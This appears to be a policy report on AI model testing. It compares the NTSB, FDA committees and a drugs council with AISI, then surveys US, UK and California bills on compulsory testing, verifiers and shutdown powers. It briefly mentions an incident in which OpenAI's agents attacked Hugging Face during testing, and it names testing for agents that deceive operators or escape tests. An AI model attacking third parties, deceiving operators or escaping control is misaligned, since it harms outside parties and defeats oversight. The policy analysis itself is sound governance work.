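### Five conditions for influence without command

The three bodies differ in five ways that help to explain how much their advice achieves.

| | NTSB | FDA committees | Drugs council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to evidence | Yes, by subpoena | No, but the FDA gets data from the company | No |
| Duty on someone to reply in public | Yes, within 90 days | Only in part: the FDA must decide on the drug | Not in the Act |
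| Published findings | Yes | Yes, in open meetings | Yes |
| Protected leadership | Set terms and limits on removal | No, the FDA picks the members | No |
| Regulator able to act on the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, ministers with Parliament's approval |

No single condition is enough to ensure that advice is followed. The drugs council publishes its advice to a government that can act on it, but the government still rejected its advice on cannabis. The NTSB meets all five conditions better than most bodies could, and the FAA still refused to set common standards for air tours. FDA committees have few formal protections, but the agency usually agrees with them, probably because it asks them about decisions it has to make anyway.

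The conditions also depend on one another. A body without its own evidence can publish little that the company or minister could not dismiss. A duty to reply is more useful when the advice is public, because outsiders can then compare the reply with the advice. A body is more likely to publish something its government dislikes if its leadership is protected.

Cost and politics seem to matter at least as much as the five conditions. The transportation secretary quickly accepted advice about one helicopter route, while Congress has spent months on equipment for much of the country's fleet. The three bodies should not be ranked by success rate, because the NTSB's 82% counts actions that may have taken years, the FDA figures compare votes with yes-or-no decisions, and there is no comparable figure here for the drugs council.

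AISI clearly meets only one of the five conditions, publication, and meets it only partly. Companies don't have to respond publicly to its findings, and Britain has no regulator that can stop a release on AISI's advice. The American centre had even less protection in 2026, when it lost two directors and stopped publishing its model assessments. The EU's scientific panel does at least have a regulator that can act on its advice.

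### Where the comparison fails

The NTSB begins work after a crash, when the harm is undisputed, the wreckage is available, and the deaths put pressure on officials to respond. An AI tester who examines an unreleased model usually has only a prediction of harm, and a company can reasonably argue that the danger would not appear in normal use. Even good advice will therefore tend to be less persuasive than a crash report. The closest AI equivalent to an NTSB inquiry is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but METR had no power to demand records from OpenAI.

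A company can't sell a drug until the government approves it, so it has to supply evidence and wait, whereas in Britain and the United States a company can normally release an AI model unless someone stops it. An FDA committee that raises doubts about a drug can delay its sale because the agency already controls the sale, but AISI can't delay a model's release by raising doubts unless the company agrees. Copying the committees' public votes without the approval requirement would therefore leave out the more powerful part of the system.

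A medicine also stays chemically the same after the committee votes. AI companies change their models and safeguards during testing and after release, so a recommendation may be out of date within weeks. The NTSB can wait several years for a regulator to accept its advice because many of the same aircraft will still be flying, but AISI cannot because the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

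## Proposals to make testing and access a legal duty

Congress gave American crash investigators the power to subpoena records, but no law in the United States or Britain gives government scientists a comparable right to test a frontier model. Several proposals would create that right or require companies to open their models to private auditors. The table shows the main proposals as of early December 2026.

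| Proposal | Who would test | Access owed | After a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Code, training data and weights, on request | A report to the company; no power to block | Before a Senate committee |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | National Security Agency (NSA) | Covered models before release | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Before two House committees |
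| Bills to put the US testing centre in law | The centre | None | Voluntary changes | One approved in committee |
| OpenAI's proposal | The centre | The most powerful models before release | Unclear | A policy paper |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside groups | "Continuous" testing | Undecided | Principles without a bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Records, staff and systems | The commerce secretary could suspend the model | Sponsor is rewriting it |
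| California recommendations | Licensed private verifiers | "Sufficient" access | The state could order a shutdown | Need legislation |

### Testing without a pass mark

The broadest right of access is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and give the department whatever it needs to run the programme. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

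The department's testers would attack each model with jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect from real attackers, and give the company a report on the risks. A company that had cooperated could release the model even if it did badly in the tests, because the ban applies only to companies that refuse to take part. This fits the bill's purpose, which is to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

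The bill may also reach models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could arguably ask for the weights long before release. The EU's law is much less clear on this point.

The bill has some serious gaps, though. It contains no rules for protecting the weights, although a thief could gain more from them than from almost anything else a company owns. It sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't say what counts as taking part, so the department could claim that a company has not taken part until the department's testers finish. Changing the computing threshold would require a vote in Congress, so if companies learned to get the same abilities from less computing, their models would fall outside the law until Congress acted.

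In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". One part of a long draft bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has section headings that match those in the senators' proposal, so the programme may have a second Republican backer.

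### Putting the American testing centre in law

Bills to establish the Commerce Department's testing centre by statute have more support and would change less. The House Science Committee approved one of them, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032 and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call (2026). This would change the centre's acronym from CAISSI back to CAISI. An earlier House draft, from June, proposed $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

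Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in February (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). Like the House bill, it relies on voluntary standards. Either bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis, but companies could still refuse it access to their models.

On the day Trump signed his June order, which rules out mandatory licensing under its own scheme, OpenAI called for stronger measures. Its paper "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" proposed compulsory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the centre, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. In *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, The Decoder suspects a mixture of real concern and self-interest, because large, rich companies can cope with a review more easily than their rivals.

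Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored the voluntary Senate bill but has since moved towards legal requirements. Under the framework she released in October, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones, and the government and outside groups would test them continuously. An aide told reporters that penalties could be civil or criminal but that the details would not be settled until there was a bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

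### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
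- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and undergo an audit every year.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

The annual auditor checks whether the company follows its safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entitles verifiers to unredacted records and to the company's staff and systems. The company can impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The text does not mention weights or versions without safeguards,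 though "systems" could cover both.

A plan is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because a verifier might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic. Two verifiers could reasonably reach opposite answers, and the company chooses which one to hire.

A verifier that finds a weakness recommends corrections. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding.

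A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

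#### State laws on auditors

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits every year from 2028. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices. In September 2026, after the summer's attacks, he asked state agencies to reconsider several of the ideas he had rejected, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

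Two recent California laws prepare for compulsory audits by regulating the auditors. Random Lengths News reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The recommendations that Governor Newsom published on 18 November would require developers to submit to testing. State standards would replace the companies' own, and licensed verifiers would turn the state standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

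California could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

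#### How auditors differ from government testers

A private auditor works under contract for the company it examines. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The FRONTIER Act bars companies from tying payment for an annual audit to its result, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year. California's advisers suggest the state might assign auditors to companies, which would deal with the problem more directly.

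Government testers don't depend on the company for business, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. But they answer to politicians, and the White House stopped the American centre's reports. Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the work by subject. National security experts would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups would test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. This seems sensible, though hacking ability belongs in both categories.

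The Trump administration may prefer a third design, in which the industry regulates itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, expects officials to let the six companies that signed the White House accord set common standards, with some government oversight. His model is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But that body has thousands of members and an independent board, and Nguyen thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He would add public-interest groups, business users and government laboratories as members.

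### The elections and the veto

In November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and any bill the old one has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat supported compulsory testing, four Republicans would be enough, including Hawley, who already supports it. But President Trump can veto a bill, and he has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. A strong testing law is probably out of reach until 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or another incident persuades enough Republicans to override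 him.

The bills for the testing centre have better prospects, since a Republican-led committee approved one unanimously. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI development, suggests putting money for the centre into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congress could also use such a bill to impose a duty to test models, although the White House could negotiate its removal. Wiblin also suggests that, from January, Democratic committee chairs use their existing powers to question company staff under oath, including about unpublished safety tests. This would give Congress information but not access to the models for testing.

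The elections have already affected the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would undercut the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, so she may have to go ahead without him. A Democratic majority can pass the new version in the House on its own, but a bill with no Republican author will find it harder to get four Republican votes in the Senate, and harder still to get eleven.

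At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued for consistent national rules because differing state laws cost small businesses the most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But Fiefia would give the federal government the leading role on catastrophic risks. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether states should give up their laws before Congress has shown it can pass a better law.

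### Britain and legal powers for AISI

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Ministers continued to rely on persuasion that autumn, and AISI did not seek compulsory powers.

September's events are the best argument for giving AISI legal powers, but they also show that such powers might achieve little. If Britain had required companies to let AISI test any frontier model before offering it to British customers, the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. It could have covered the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released more widely on 22 September. The White House had only made a request, so a British legal duty would have given the companies a respectable reason to decline that request. But they could also have delayed their launches in Britain, which is a smaller market to lose than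 the EU.

The argument against a legal duty is that AISI gets much of its information because it is not a regulator. AISI could keep a purely technical role if the committee's single regulator held the power to demand a model and AISI carried out the test. Companies might still share less with AISI, knowing its findings would go to the regulator, but AISI would no longer depend on a few chief executives keeping their word.

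### Secure access and candour

One drawback of compulsion is a loss of candour. In 2025 Anthropic told government testers about known weaknesses in its safeguards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could force a company to hand over a list of such weaknesses, but only if the list already existed, and engineers who expect the Energy Department to read their notes may write fewer of them.

American crash investigation suggests a partial answer, since investigators can demand evidence but leave penalties to others. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives the verifier a right to see the company's records, while the attorney general seeks fines and the commerce secretary issues emergency orders. The separation is incomplete, because everything in the verifier's report also goes to the government. Still, a company can at present refuse a test altogether, and less candour seems a smaller problem than having no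 access to the model.

### Delay and the advantage of size

A testing law may favour large companies, depending on which companies it exempts. The FRONTIER Act largely answers this concern by exempting small companies from its heaviest duties. But under the Act, a company with $4 billion in revenue could publish the weights of a very dangerous model without hiring a verifier. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no exemption for small companies, so it would cover that model, but it would also burden a start-up that had borrowed heavily to train its first model.

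Open models are the hardest to regulate through mandatory testing. The Decoder warns that compulsory reviews could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A foreign developer may not want to give its code to the US Energy Department, and Americans could still download the weights from a foreign website. A testing law would therefore limit American companies' use of such models in their products more than it would limit criminals' access to them.

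Delay is easier to limit. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill sets a deadline for the government's review, which protects companies from a slow agency. But the deadline also lets a government that dislikes the law easily weaken it by understaffing the testers.

### Accountability and political misuse

Officials could use a law meant to stop dangerous models against a company they dislike. Critics of compulsory powers can point to June 2026, when the government took Anthropic's models off the market during a dispute with the company. But the government did this without a testing law, so rejecting such a law may leave it using improvised powers without the limits a law could set.

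The FRONTIER Act has the most careful limits. The secretary would have to give reasons for an order and say what would end it, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and a court could review the result. The act would also be the only means by which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may not prevent a repeat of the June action against Anthropic, because a future secretary could cite the danger from foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, and use export law again.

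Licensing would also remain under political control. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. A government that wanted a particular answer could put pressure on a verifier through its licence.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

A company barred from releasing a model under one of these laws would probably sue. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before it is published. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech. The appeal court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

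*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if weights were protected, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval system for releases, provided it had proper procedural safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearings and court review would help it meet that condition. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no appeal procedure of its own, though a company could comply by cooperating with the test, whatever the result. Secrecy orders on AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

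Another obstacle is the "major questions" doctrine, under which a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think Congress would therefore have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models. That would make it hard for a president to base a licensing system on old statutes, which strengthens the case for legislation. The doctrine does not restrict California, although the First Amendment does.

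Mark and Scher worry more about slow rulemaking than about constitutional challenges. Federal agencies usually have to consult the public before they make rules, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its most important rules. Companies may replace their best models in that time. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, so they may be inclined to think restrictions would survive in court. No court has yet decided whether a model's weights are speech.
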